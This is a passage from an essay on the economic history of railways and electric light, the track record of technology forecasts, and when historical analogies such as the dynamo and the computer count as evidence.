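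Fogel regarded the social saving as an upper bound on the gain from railways. Suppose railways carry 100 tons at $1 a ton and canals would charge $1.50, so the social saving is $50. At the canal price, shippers might send only 60 tons, paying $30 more for them, and give up the other 40, each worth at most 50 cents more than the rail price. If those 40 tons were worth 25 cents more on average, the loss is another $10, and the true gain from railways is $40. This reasoning assumes that prices elsewhere in the economy reflect costs, so that workers and machines no longer needed for the lost trade would be worth just as much in other jobs. Paul David, who later wrote about the electric factory, was among those who disputed Fogel's conclusion.

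Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, replaced the shipping bill with a measure of each county's access to markets. Roughly, this is the sum over all other counties of

L / τ^θ,

where L is a county's population, τ is the cost of trading with it, and θ shows how sharply trade shrinks as that cost rises. If θ is 4, halving the cost of reaching a city makes the city count for sixteen times as much. A new line can therefore help a county hundreds of miles away, which is easy to miss when adding up freight costs route by route. Donaldson and Hornbeck then looked at land prices. Workers and capital can move to wherever they earn most, but land can't, so the benefit of a better location should end up in the price of land. Their loss from removing the railways, expressed as a yearly sum, was only moderately larger than Fogel's.

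The next estimate was several times larger. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, used census data on manufacturers and dropped the assumption that prices reflect costs. A mill might spend $100 on cotton, wages and machines and sell its cloth for $130, but be unable to expand because it can't borrow or its market is too small. If a railway brings new customers, the mill might spend $200 and sell $260 of cloth. It is no more efficient than before, since each dollar still yields $1.30. But if the extra $100 of inputs would have produced only $100 of goods elsewhere, the country is $30 richer. Fogel's method doesn't count that $30. Land prices miss it too, because the mill doesn't pay it to landowners.

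Allowing for such gaps, *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (Hornbeck, 2025), a set of lecture slides, estimates that the loss without railways would have been 27 percent of GDP. If the country had built a proposed network of extra canals instead, the loss would still have been 24 percent. Canals were the main reason Fogel thought the country could have managed without railways, but in this estimate the extra canals would have recovered only 3 of the 27 points.

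The larger figure depends on the gaps between revenue and cost being real. If the census left out some costs, such as the owner's unpaid work or the risk of losing the mill, then part of the $30 covered those costs, and expanding the mill would gain the country less. Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* explains that the gains from the railways were largest where markets were most distorted, because expanding a business with a 10 percent margin adds more than expanding one with a 5 percent margin.

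The same disagreement could arise over electric light. By Fogel's method, its value in 1890 was what it saved compared with gas, which was very little. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's method would also require asking whether longer shop hours or night shifts let profitable firms expand. Nobody seems to have estimated this for light, and Fouquet's figures cover only what consumers gained.

### Benefits and harms outside GDP

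Output statistics leave out unpaid work, and lighting a home used to take a lot of it. In May 1743 the household of Edward Holyoke, the president of Harvard, spent two days making 78 pounds of tallow candles, according to the BBC. Six months later he noted in his diary that they were all gone. Home-made candles don't count towards GDP, so GDP didn't capture the gain when households stopped making them, or the time people saved by no longer trimming wicks and cleaning lamps. Some benefits also went to people who had bought no light. Fouquet, for example, credits street lighting with reducing crime in towns.

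The harms are missing too. Nordhaus told the radio journalists Kestenbaum and Goldstein that kerosene "lit the world and saved the whales", which people had been killing for lamp oil. The price of whale oil did not include the loss of the whales. Power stations brought coal smoke, and Bresnahan and Gordon judge that American air grew dirtier until some point in the twentieth century, when natural gas and regulation began to clean it up.

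Artificial light can brighten the night sky and disturb wildlife, and people use more of it as it gets cheaper. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports that the average person in Britain used 37,000 times as much light in 2000 as in 1700. Jeff Tsao and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), concluded that growing demand for light had almost exactly cancelled the energy saved by more efficient lamps. *Artificial light at night* (2023) describes some of the new lighting on façades, bridges, cliffs and beaches, and in bright billboards beside busy roads. GDP includes spending on electricity for such lighting but subtracts nothing for the loss of visible stars.

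Hulten notes that some critics think growth figures are too low because they miss improvements in goods, while others think they are too high because they miss environmental damage. For light, the two errors do not cancel neatly, because most of the benefit comes from the first tenth of the light people use, while much of the harm comes from light that few would miss. Fouquet concludes more generally that where energy use harms others, people could cut their consumption by about a tenth and lose little, and society might be better off.

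## How often did people overrate new technologies?

Nearly every technology whose early critics people now quote succeeded, including electric light, the telephone, the railway and the laser. Rosenberg deliberately drew his anecdotes from important innovations, and he conceded in his paper on uncertainty that "the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail". Using such cases to show that people usually underrate new technologies is selection bias, because the cases were chosen for how they turned out.

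Luc Soete, an economist who commented on the paper at the 1996 conference, suspected that the choice of cases was biased in another way. He suggested that historians are interested in technologies that surprised people, so their examples would be full of surprises even if most important technologies had developed much as expected. He wanted a complete list of the major technologies of the past two centuries, and a rule for what counted as major, before he trusted the pattern.

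### What laughter is worth as evidence

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose experts assess 1,000 inventions early on, 10 of which later become great. They dismiss 6 of those 10 and 891 of the other 990.

| | Become great | Do not | Total | Chance of greatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismiss it | 6 | 891 | 897 | 0.7% |
| Experts take it seriously | 4 | 99 | 103 | 3.9% |
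| All inventions | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

An invention that these experts take seriously is almost six times as likely to become great as one they dismiss. They overrate 99 inventions and underrate 6. A historian who studies only the great inventions will find that the experts dismissed most of them, and may conclude that experts know nothing. That historian will miss the 99 overrated inventions, which have been forgotten.

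The 1 percent in the bottom row is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a whole group. An expert's dismissal lowers the chance from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, so it is weak evidence against an invention. It would be evidence in the invention's favour only if experts dismissed a larger share of the great inventions than of the rest, but here they dismiss 60 percent of the great ones and 90 percent of the others. Collections of embarrassing quotations leave out correct dismissals, so they can help us estimate the 60 percent but not the 90 percent.

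The failure rate depends on the kind of product or technology. Joel Mokyr, in his reply to Rosenberg, mentioned that 70 percent of new supermarket products are gone within a year, even though their makers had thought them worth selling. About nine in ten drugs that companies begin testing on people never reach the market. No one has a comparable figure for technologies that might be the next electricity, partly because people disagree about which ones to count.

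Mokyr also disputed Rosenberg's view that many bad forecasts came from a failure of imagination. Writers from Roger Bacon to Jules Verne had imagined plenty, he argued, but what they imagined overlapped very little with what happened. Fifty years before he wrote, people who thought about the future expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. Many feared that governments would use technology to control everyone, and Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* described machines that had made workers redundant. Few of them foresaw cheap computers and communications in private hands. If Mokyr is right, the same people overrated rockets and underrated computers, so it makes little sense to ask whether they were too gloomy or too hopeful about technology in general.

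### Atomic power, Concorde and the railway mania

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers in New York that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". This was not quite a promise of free power. On television a few days later, he compared it to water, for which many towns then charged households a flat fee because reading meters was not worth the trouble. Strauss's son later said his father had been thinking of nuclear fusion, which the commission was then researching in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this and concluded that Strauss meant ordinary reactors, which split uranium.

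It was a bad forecast on either reading. Reactor fuel is cheap, but it is a small part of the bill. Customers also pay for the reactor and the wires that deliver the power, which would cost as much even if uranium were free. American utilities that started building reactors between 1966 and 1977 paid about three times their original estimates, according to government figures.

Engineers had been more careful than Strauss. In the early 1950s the head of research at General Electric, which ran reactors for the government, had warned that atomic power would be expensive. Confidence grew later. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would rise from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The forecast must refer to nuclear stations, because 3,700 megawatts is far too small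 for the Community's whole electricity supply. In 2000 the six countries that were members in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear power, a quarter of the forecast. Nuclear power was still useful, and France got most of its electricity from it, but its promoters had overrated it.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, was less useful. When the British and French governments agreed to build it in 1962, they expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. By the time it entered service in 1976, they had spent more than £1 billion. British prices had roughly tripled over that period, but even after adjusting for inflation the cost had at least doubled. Airlines took out options on more than 70 aircraft, but nearly all of the airlines later withdrew. Only the two national airlines flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. Rosenberg called it a spectacular success as a flying machine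 but "a financial disaster", which cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

The planners' belief in faster airliners rested on a long trend. A typical airliner of the late 1930s flew at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 flew at about 600. Another tripling in the next 20 years or so would have meant 1,800 miles an hour by about 1980. Concorde, at 1,350, was slower than that, but airliners today fly no faster than the 707. Supersonic aircraft make a loud boom, and several governments, including the American one, banned supersonic flight over land. Fuel also became expensive after 1973, and the Boeing 747 carried about four times as many passengers as Concorde at a much lower cost for each.

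British railway investors were right about the technology but still lost money. Between 1845 and 1847, Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of new line, about four times the length then open, but companies never built around a third of it. Railway shares doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. By 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their peak value, even though passengers were making more than twice as many journeys as in 1845.

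Competition explains how both could happen. Suppose a line between two towns costs £1 million and makes a profit of £100,000 a year, a return of 10 percent, which is what the best companies were paying in the mid-1840s. Promoters then build a rival line for another £1 million. Lower fares attract more passengers, and the two lines together make £130,000 a year, or 6.5 percent of what they cost. Someone who bought £100 shares for £200 at the height of the boom earns 3.25 percent, while passengers travel more often and pay less. The investors had judged the demand for railways fairly well, but did not allow for how many others had reached the same judgment. British investors in electric light made the same mistake in 1882.

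### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the railway mania, writes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that people are right to think technology forecasts are far too optimistic, though he makes exceptions for mobile phones and computers. Neither the three cases of overrating nor the case of the telephone can settle whether he is right. A better test is to take a whole set of old forecasts and check how accurate each one was.

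Several people have checked old forecasts against what happened. Albright's study covered 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as "very likely" by 2000. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) scored forecasts from 16 reports that governments, institutes and international bodies published between 1964 and 2000. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked the firm Arb Research to look through the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, chosen because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. In the same year, the programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

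| Scored by | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | up to 33 | average mark of "okay" or better from eight judges | about 45% |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | 10 or more | event happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 35% (technology 37%) |
| Arb Research for Karnofsky | several hundred, by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | mostly 30 or more | graders thought it had come true | Asimov and Clarke about 50%, Heinlein about 35% |
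| Luu | published predictions of Ray Kurzweil, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon | various | Luu thought it had come true | 7%, 3% and 10% |

Kahn and Wiener are the clearest case of overrating, because they said how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks they meant that this many would come true, because their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to chances between 17 and 83 percent. The main list was supposed to be likelier, so each of its items should have had a chance above 83 percent. About 45 percent of its items came true.

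Albright's strict pass rule explains some of the gap. Judges gave 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one, 3 for "not yet", and 4 or 5 for failures, and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. A forecast with seven 2s and one 3 therefore failed. A majority vote would probably have passed more forecasts, but it seems unlikely to have doubled the number.

The judges' favourites included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. They ranked human hibernation for months or years, and nuclear explosives for digging and mining, lowest. John Kay, a British economist, made the same distinction as Mokyr in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that someone who in 1966 had projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life would have expected "far more than actually occurred",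 and would have underestimated change only in electronics. One of his examples was automated shops, which he said were feasible but unwanted. That was truer in 1998 than it is now.

Leaving out a dozen extreme cases, Mullins had about 420 forecasts. The predicted event happened near the predicted date in 152 of them and at some other time in 84. In the rest, about 44 percent, it had not happened. For an invention, that usually means the forecaster overrated it, but the count also includes forecasts of population and economic growth, where a wrong figure is not a sign of overrating anything. The 1964 forecasts came almost entirely from a panel of experts consulted by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. About two-thirds of the events that experts predicted in this way had not happened, and the others had happened six years earlier than predicted, on average. Part of that six-year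 gap may come from the way the forecasts were worded, since some of the predicted inventions seem to have existed before 1964.

As a baseline for these hit rates, Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time, and she concluded that every forecasting method did better than guessing. But the experts scored 17 percent, which supports only the conclusion that they were not clearly worse than chance. Her calculation also assumes that every event happens within 59 years, which makes guessing look easier than it is for an invention that may never arrive. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was not convinced by the comparison.

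The forecasts also vary in difficulty. Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 percent, which Caplan achieved by making very cautious predictions and betting against rash ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed 1990s predictions of what armies would have by 2020 and gave them an average accuracy of 0.76. These forecasters may have been better than Kahn and Wiener, but they may also have had an easier job, since armies take decades to develop weapons and many of the projects had probably already begun.

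The score depends even more on who does the marking. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and an admirer of Kurzweil, counted 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct, or 86 percent. Luu marked the same list and got 7 percent. Karnofsky, going by two other assessments, calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, objects to how he judges such records. When careful people differ twelvefold over one list, the wording of the predictions is probably at fault. One 1964 forecast said that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a single vaccine against everything or just wide use of existing vaccines.

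When Kurzweil made a checkable prediction, he overrated the pace of change. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu estimates that it was then rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which could not go on forever.

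Extending a trend, as Kurzweil and the planners of Concorde did, has the best record of any common forecasting method. In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on numerical trends were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for expert opinion. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that numerical methods did better. Their sample was 310 forecasts whose outcome they could verify, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), and a follow-up used 1,055. More of the events that experts predicted eventually happened, but the experts were worse at predicting when. The RAND panel's forecasts showed the reverse pattern. Extending a trend seems to be a good method on average, but it fails badly when the trend stops.

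In Luu's comparison, the failed futurists applied one or two big ideas to every subject, while the good forecasters knew a field deeply and learned from their mistakes. But he chose the good forecasters because he remembered them as having been right, and he warns that this may bias the comparison. Wise's finding that expertise helped little does not have this problem, because he did not choose his forecasters by their success.

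All these studies miss the technologies that forecasters failed to predict, because they score only the predictions on a list. Kahn and Wiener could lose marks for predicting hibernation, but not for anything they left off their list. Scored forecasts are therefore a good measure of how often people overrated technologies but a poor measure of how often they underrated them, while Rosenberg's anecdotes have the opposite fault.

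### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, usually gets the credit for the saying that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The reactions to Edison's 1878 announcement fit the saying well, since gas investors panicked too soon and *The Spectator* dismissed electric motors.

Mullins plotted the error in each forecast date against the number of years the forecaster had looked ahead, and found no tendency for events forecast for the near future to arrive late and those forecast for the distant future to arrive early. The only hint of a trend came from the dozen extreme cases, and it was in the opposite direction, with longer forecasts slightly too hopeful. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasters were as likely to allow too much time as too little.

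However, this comparison includes only events that happened. It leaves out the forecasts that failed outright, which made up 44 percent of Mullins's total, and for inventions nearly all of these were too optimistic. A sample evenly balanced between early and late arrivals therefore leans towards overrating once the failed forecasts are counted. The scoring studies also have a selection bias, though in the opposite direction from the one in the anecdotes.

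Hit rates do not settle the matter either. In Mullins's sample they were almost the same for forecasts of 10 years (34 percent), 11 to 20 years (33 percent) and more than 20 years (36 percent). But she allowed a ten-year forecast to be off by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so longer forecasts had more room for error. Fye and colleagues, whose sample included shorter forecasts, found that accuracy was lower for longer forecasts.

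None of this refutes Amara's law, because these studies measure whether predicted events happened, and he was talking about the size of a technology's effects. A forecast that businesses would use computers widely counts as one success, whether computers improved people's lives a little or a lot. His law may well be true of technologies that last. But when people test it by looking back over 50 years, they look at technologies that are still around, which are the ones most likely to have exceeded their early forecasts. Strauss's forecast of cheap electricity was too optimistic in the short run and still is, more than 70 years later. Concorde last flew in 2003, and no airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since.

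## When does a historical analogy count as evidence?

A historical analogy can rest on many similarities and still lead to a wrong forecast. When the British and French governments agreed to build Concorde in 1962, jet airliners had been crossing the Atlantic for four years. They flew nearly twice as fast as the propeller aircraft before them and quickly took most of the passengers. Concorde would also use jet engines, fly the same routes and offer the same customers another large gain in speed. The resemblance was closer than any between electricity and a later invention, yet the forecast that airlines would buy Concorde was wrong. Philosophers have tried to work out what an analogy needs besides similarities.

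### Similarities, differences and open points

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse set out an analogy in two columns, one for the familiar case (the source) and one for the unfamiliar case (the target). Using terms from John Maynard Keynes, she called the known similarities the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy and the points not yet known to be either the neutral analogy. Her layout applied to Concorde in 1962 would look like this.

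| | Jet airliner | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | much faster than earlier aircraft | much faster than earlier aircraft |
| Negative analogy | no sonic boom | a sonic boom at full speed |
| Neutral analogy | cheaper to run per seat than earlier aircraft | not yet known |
| Conclusion | airlines around the world bought it | airlines around the world will buy it |

The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count the properties the two things share. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90 percent chance that they share any other property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives two reasons why this fails. Nobody can say how to count properties, and the people who list them are rarely neutral, since advocates look for similarities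 and critics for differences.

Some similarities count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but life was more likely then because cold hinders it. Similarly, a machine that pays off only after firms rebuild their premises resembles the electric motor more than a machine that works anywhere does, but this similarity is a reason to expect a later payoff.

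Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the predicted one. The philosopher Paul Bartha starts from that link in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He first explains how the known features of the source are connected with its outcome, then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target or whether some difference would break it. For Concorde, this means asking why airlines bought jets. If they bought them for speed alone, the analogy was sound. If they also needed a lower cost per seat, the analogy depended on Concorde's cost per seat, a row of the table that was still unknown in 1962.

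Bartha doesn't require an analogy to rest on a known cause, since a strong correlation can be enough. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too. He didn't know of any cause linking the smell to this attraction. He concluded, "Let the experiment be made", and many analogies can justify no more than a test. Franklin's guess could be tested in a few years, but a forecast about a technology's long-run value may take decades to test.

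Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule will separate good analogies from bad ones. In his view, a fact about the particular case justifies each inference. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountain tops catching the sun, as happens on earth at dawn. Norton argues that the earth was only a convenient example, and that Galileo could equally have used a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. His inference relied on the fact that light travels in straight lines and casts shadows on any uneven body.

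Engineers test their analogies by measurement. The process that slows a hot gas flowing through a tube also carries its heat to the tube's walls, so engineers can estimate the heat loss, which is hard to measure, from the friction, which is easy to measure. When they tested this analogy, they found it was roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids.

On Norton's view, the forty years that factories took to benefit from electricity do not by themselves support a forecast that a new technology will take decades. Better support would be evidence that firms must rebuild their workplaces before they benefit from the technology, and that most of those workplaces are new. Anyone who can establish this by visiting firms no longer needs electricity as a premise, although its history may have suggested what to look for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Norton's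 approach is of little help when nobody knows what the two cases have in common. That is often the situation with a new technology.

### How much a similarity is worth

Even without a general rule, a record of past cases can show how much a similarity is worth as evidence. The calculation is

odds of success, given the feature = overall odds of success × (share of successes with the feature / share of failures with it).

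The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the feature is equally common among successes and failures and has no value as evidence. In the example of 1,000 imaginary inventions, of which 10 became great, experts dismissed 60 percent of the successes and 90 percent of the failures, so the ratio for being dismissed by experts is two-thirds. Here are two more features that an invention might share with electricity, also with made-up figures.

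| Feature | Great inventions with it | Others with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of greatness, given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters say it will change every industry | 9 of 10 | 594 of 990 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Firms in five unrelated industries already pay for it | 8 of 10 | 40 of 990 | 20 | 17% |

Only the column for the other inventions shows that one feature is nearly worthless and the other quite informative.

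We can combine several features by multiplying their ratios only if the features are independent. Suppose an enthusiast adds a third feature, that the invention has "broad commercial demand", which just restates that five industries paid for it. If he counts it separately, again with a ratio of 20, his estimate of the chance of greatness rises from 17 to 80 percent. This mistake is easy to make with the criteria for a general-purpose technology, because a technology that is useful for many jobs is usually useful in many places too.

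A comparison with electricity alone gives no ratio, because it is a sample of one success and no failures. Estimating a ratio would require a list of failed technologies and a record of what each looked like when it was new. Most people who hear that something is the new electricity also already know what electricity did, so the comparison should not change their minds. An analogy can reasonably help someone form a first estimate for an idea they have never considered, but hearing it a tenth time should not raise that estimate.

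### One lamp in two classes

The ratio also depends on which past cases are counted, which is known as the reference-class problem. Two writers used different base rates to judge Edison's lamp and reached opposite conclusions. The doubter in *The Engineer* used a base rate for incandescent lamps, hundreds of which had come and gone. The believer in *The Spectator* used one for Edison's inventions, based mostly on his record with the phonograph.

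Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A hundred failed lamps and no successes give a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. Edison's record might include three successes (a telegraph that sent four messages over one wire, a telephone transmitter and the phonograph) and one failure, a vote-counting machine that no legislature wanted. That gives a chance of 4 in 6, or about 67 percent. The two writers could have agreed on every fact and still reached opposite forecasts by counting different records.

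Bartha's question of what produced the outcome helps here. The earlier lamps had failed mainly for lack of a good vacuum, which the new mercury pump supplied, so the hundred failures were poor evidence about a lamp made with that pump. Edison's record was not very good evidence either, because the chemist Joseph Swan, who had no such record, made a working carbon lamp in Newcastle at about the same time with the same kind of pump. The right comparison class was carbon lamps in a near-perfect vacuum, but almost none existed in 1879. A class narrow enough to leave out irrelevant cases usually has few members.

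Forecasters who start from a base rate tend to be more accurate over many questions than those who start from the details of the case. But the base rate has to come from a class that an invention can be placed in before anyone knows how it turns out. "General-purpose technologies" is not such a class, because a technology gets the name by spreading through the economy. Every technology in the class is a success, so putting a young invention there assumes that it will succeed too.

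### Attempts to make the method stricter

In the early 1960s NASA paid for a study of how space exploration might affect society. *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish, came out of that study and tested a single analogy at book length. Historians and economists each examined one area of the railway's influence, such as business management, politics or the American imagination. Mazlish drew some general lessons, including that a great invention helps some places and harms others, and that its effects change as it develops.

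One contributor, Robert Fogel, had just estimated that railways saved the America of 1890 only a few percent of national output. If he was right, people who justified the space programme as the next railway were promising less than they thought. The comparison was also misleading about the kind of benefit to expect. Railways carry people and goods, but most of the practical benefit of space has come from satellites that handle information for weather forecasts, communication and navigation. Careful study of a historical case cannot make up for this kind of mismatch.

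Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught history to officials at Harvard, wanted a method that a busy person could use in a few minutes. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advised listing what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then its likenesses to and differences from any past case that comes to mind. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey from a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, the American government decided to vaccinate the whole population. A list of differences would have included antibiotics, which doctors lacked in 1918, when bacterial pneumonia killed many flu patients. The pandemic never came, and more than 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because some recipients had developed a rare paralysis.

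Their lists are a simpler version of Hesse's table and, like it, don't show which differences matter. The lists probably help mainly by slowing people down. The vaccination decision was not obviously foolish, since even a small chance of another pandemic like the one in 1918 could justify a large programme.

Unusually, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, have tested whether using analogies in a disciplined way improves forecasts. They described eight real conflicts, such as a pay dispute and a takeover bid, and asked people to pick what the parties would decide from a list of options. For an earlier study, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), they had collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices, and the experts using their own judgement did little better than the novices.

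Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, then asked experts to list as many similar past conflicts as they could, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the options. An administrator, rather than the expert, turned these answers into a forecast, so the expert could not simply drift back to a favourite. The results were:

- 32 percent of forecasts were right when experts used unaided judgement, which was only slightly better than chance;
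- 46 percent were right with structured analogies;
- 60 percent were right among experts who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

Working together did not help. The 60 percent figure may overstate the method's value, because experts who could recall several relevant conflicts might have forecast better anyway. The gain from 32 to 46 percent is more convincing, but the experts were forecasting decisions with a short list of possible answers. Forecasting the value of a technology over decades is a different task, and there is no comparable experiment on it.

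The procedure also doesn't prevent a biased choice of cases. Green and Armstrong later applied it to climate change, and the statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". Green and Armstrong had defined the situation to match as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". A search for past alarms will produce a different list of cases from a search for past predictions by physicists, so the choice of definition largely determines the forecast before any expert rates how similar the cases are.

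*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) proposes a way to clarify what a historical analogy covers. It separates structural consequences, which follow from a technology's mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on what people and institutions choose. The printing press had a structural consequence because it could produce thousands of identical copies, so wherever people used it, the errors of hand-copying stopped piling up. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also required translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers. When someone compares a new technology with the press, we can ask which of these two consequences they expect to see again.

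One structural consequence of the electric motor is that power can reach a machine through a wire instead of a shaft. The surge of the 1920s was largely contingent, because it also needed cheap power, expensive labour and owners ready to build new factories. An analogy can therefore carry a structural consequence over to a new technology with the same mechanism, but a contingent consequence also requires similar circumstances. The boundary is not always clear, as Qadri and colleagues admit, since what looks like a result of the mechanism may persist only because nobody has yet paid to change it.

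Analogies can also be useful without a close match. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons and found that many of them borrow concepts or look for policies that failed. In such work, a difference between the two fields can be informative, because it may explain why a policy that worked in one would not work in the other.

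### Did the dynamo predict the computer?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David addressed this puzzle in his articles on the dynamo, arguing that factories had needed about forty years to benefit from electricity, so it was too early to be disappointed with computers. His is one of the few historical analogies about technology whose forecast we can now check.

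In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his 1990 article, David warned that the analogy between computers and dynamos had many limitations if taken literally, and he described the change from one system to the next as "contingent, path-dependent". In 1999 David and Wright argued that the analogy was a good reason not to dismiss computers, but that it did not show that a surge in productivity must come, how fast computers would spread, or that their spread would follow the same curve as the dynamo's. They rejected "blind faith in historical repetition".

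They did find a striking numerical match, estimating that computers had spread through the economy of the late 1980s about as far as electric power had spread through factories around 1900. Computers and related office machines provided at most 1.5 percent of the services that American firms got from their durable equipment in 1979, and nearly 14 percent in 1990. They added that numerical matches like this are usually coincidences.

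Anyone using the analogy to predict a date would have had to choose a starting point for each technology. The factory surge began in 1919, 36 years after the first factory motor and 25 years after 1894, the year Jovanovic and Rousseau use as the start of the electric era. For computers, the starting point could be the first commercial machines in 1951 or the first microprocessor in 1971.

| Start of the computer era | Surge due after 36 years | Surge due after 25 years |
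|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 1987 | 1976 |
| 1971 | 2007 | 1996 |

American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s until the surge began in about 1996. It then grew by about 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the growth "petered out" (Frey 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*). One cell of the table is almost exactly right, but the others miss by 9 to 20 years, and nobody in 1990 could have known which to pick. David was right to leave the date open, but this makes his success less impressive, since a surge at almost any time in the following decades would have fitted.

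The mechanism is harder to judge. David and Wright compared the personal computer with group drive, the halfway stage of factory electrification. Offices had added personal computers to their large central mainframes, often using the new machines as little more than screens. Personal computers had also replaced single-purpose machines such as word processors. Typists could now produce handsome reports with charts, but their offices worked much as before. David and Wright expected larger gains once firms linked their computers in networks, used specialised devices such as supermarket scanners, and reorganised work around them.

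Shops and wholesalers did use scanners and networks to reorganise how they ordered, stored and moved goods, and they contributed a large part of the speed-up. But another part came from the makers of computers and chips, whose productivity was rising fast. That was progress in the technology itself and did not depend on customers reorganising. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2001 that 6 of 59 industries accounted for nearly all of the net speed-up, whereas the surge of the 1920s had reached nearly every group of manufacturing industries. Computers were used almost everywhere by the late 1990s, so if reorganisation around them was the main cause, the gains should have been more widespread.

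The surge also had a smaller lasting effect. If output per hour grows by 3 percent a year for nine years instead of 1.5 percent, it ends up about 14 percent higher than it would have been. That is a substantial gain, but by the middle of the 2000s growth was back to about its old rate. Productivity growth in electrified manufacturing, counting labour and capital together, slowed too, from 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s to 2 percent between 1929 and 1937. But 2 percent was still nearly three times the rate of 1889 to 1909, even though the later period included the Depression.

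In 1999 David and Wright thought the next gains might come from networked handheld or wearable devices, which would do for office and service work what putting a motor on every machine had done for factories. Such devices spread to most workers after Apple released the iPhone in 2007, but American output per hour grew more slowly in the following decade than it had before the surge.

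## Does the history support acting early?

Firms and governments usually have to decide how to respond to a new technology while its payoff is as uncertain as the computer's was in 1990. Some people conclude from the history of electricity that firms and governments should adopt new technologies early, and others that they should set safeguards early.

### The case for early adoption

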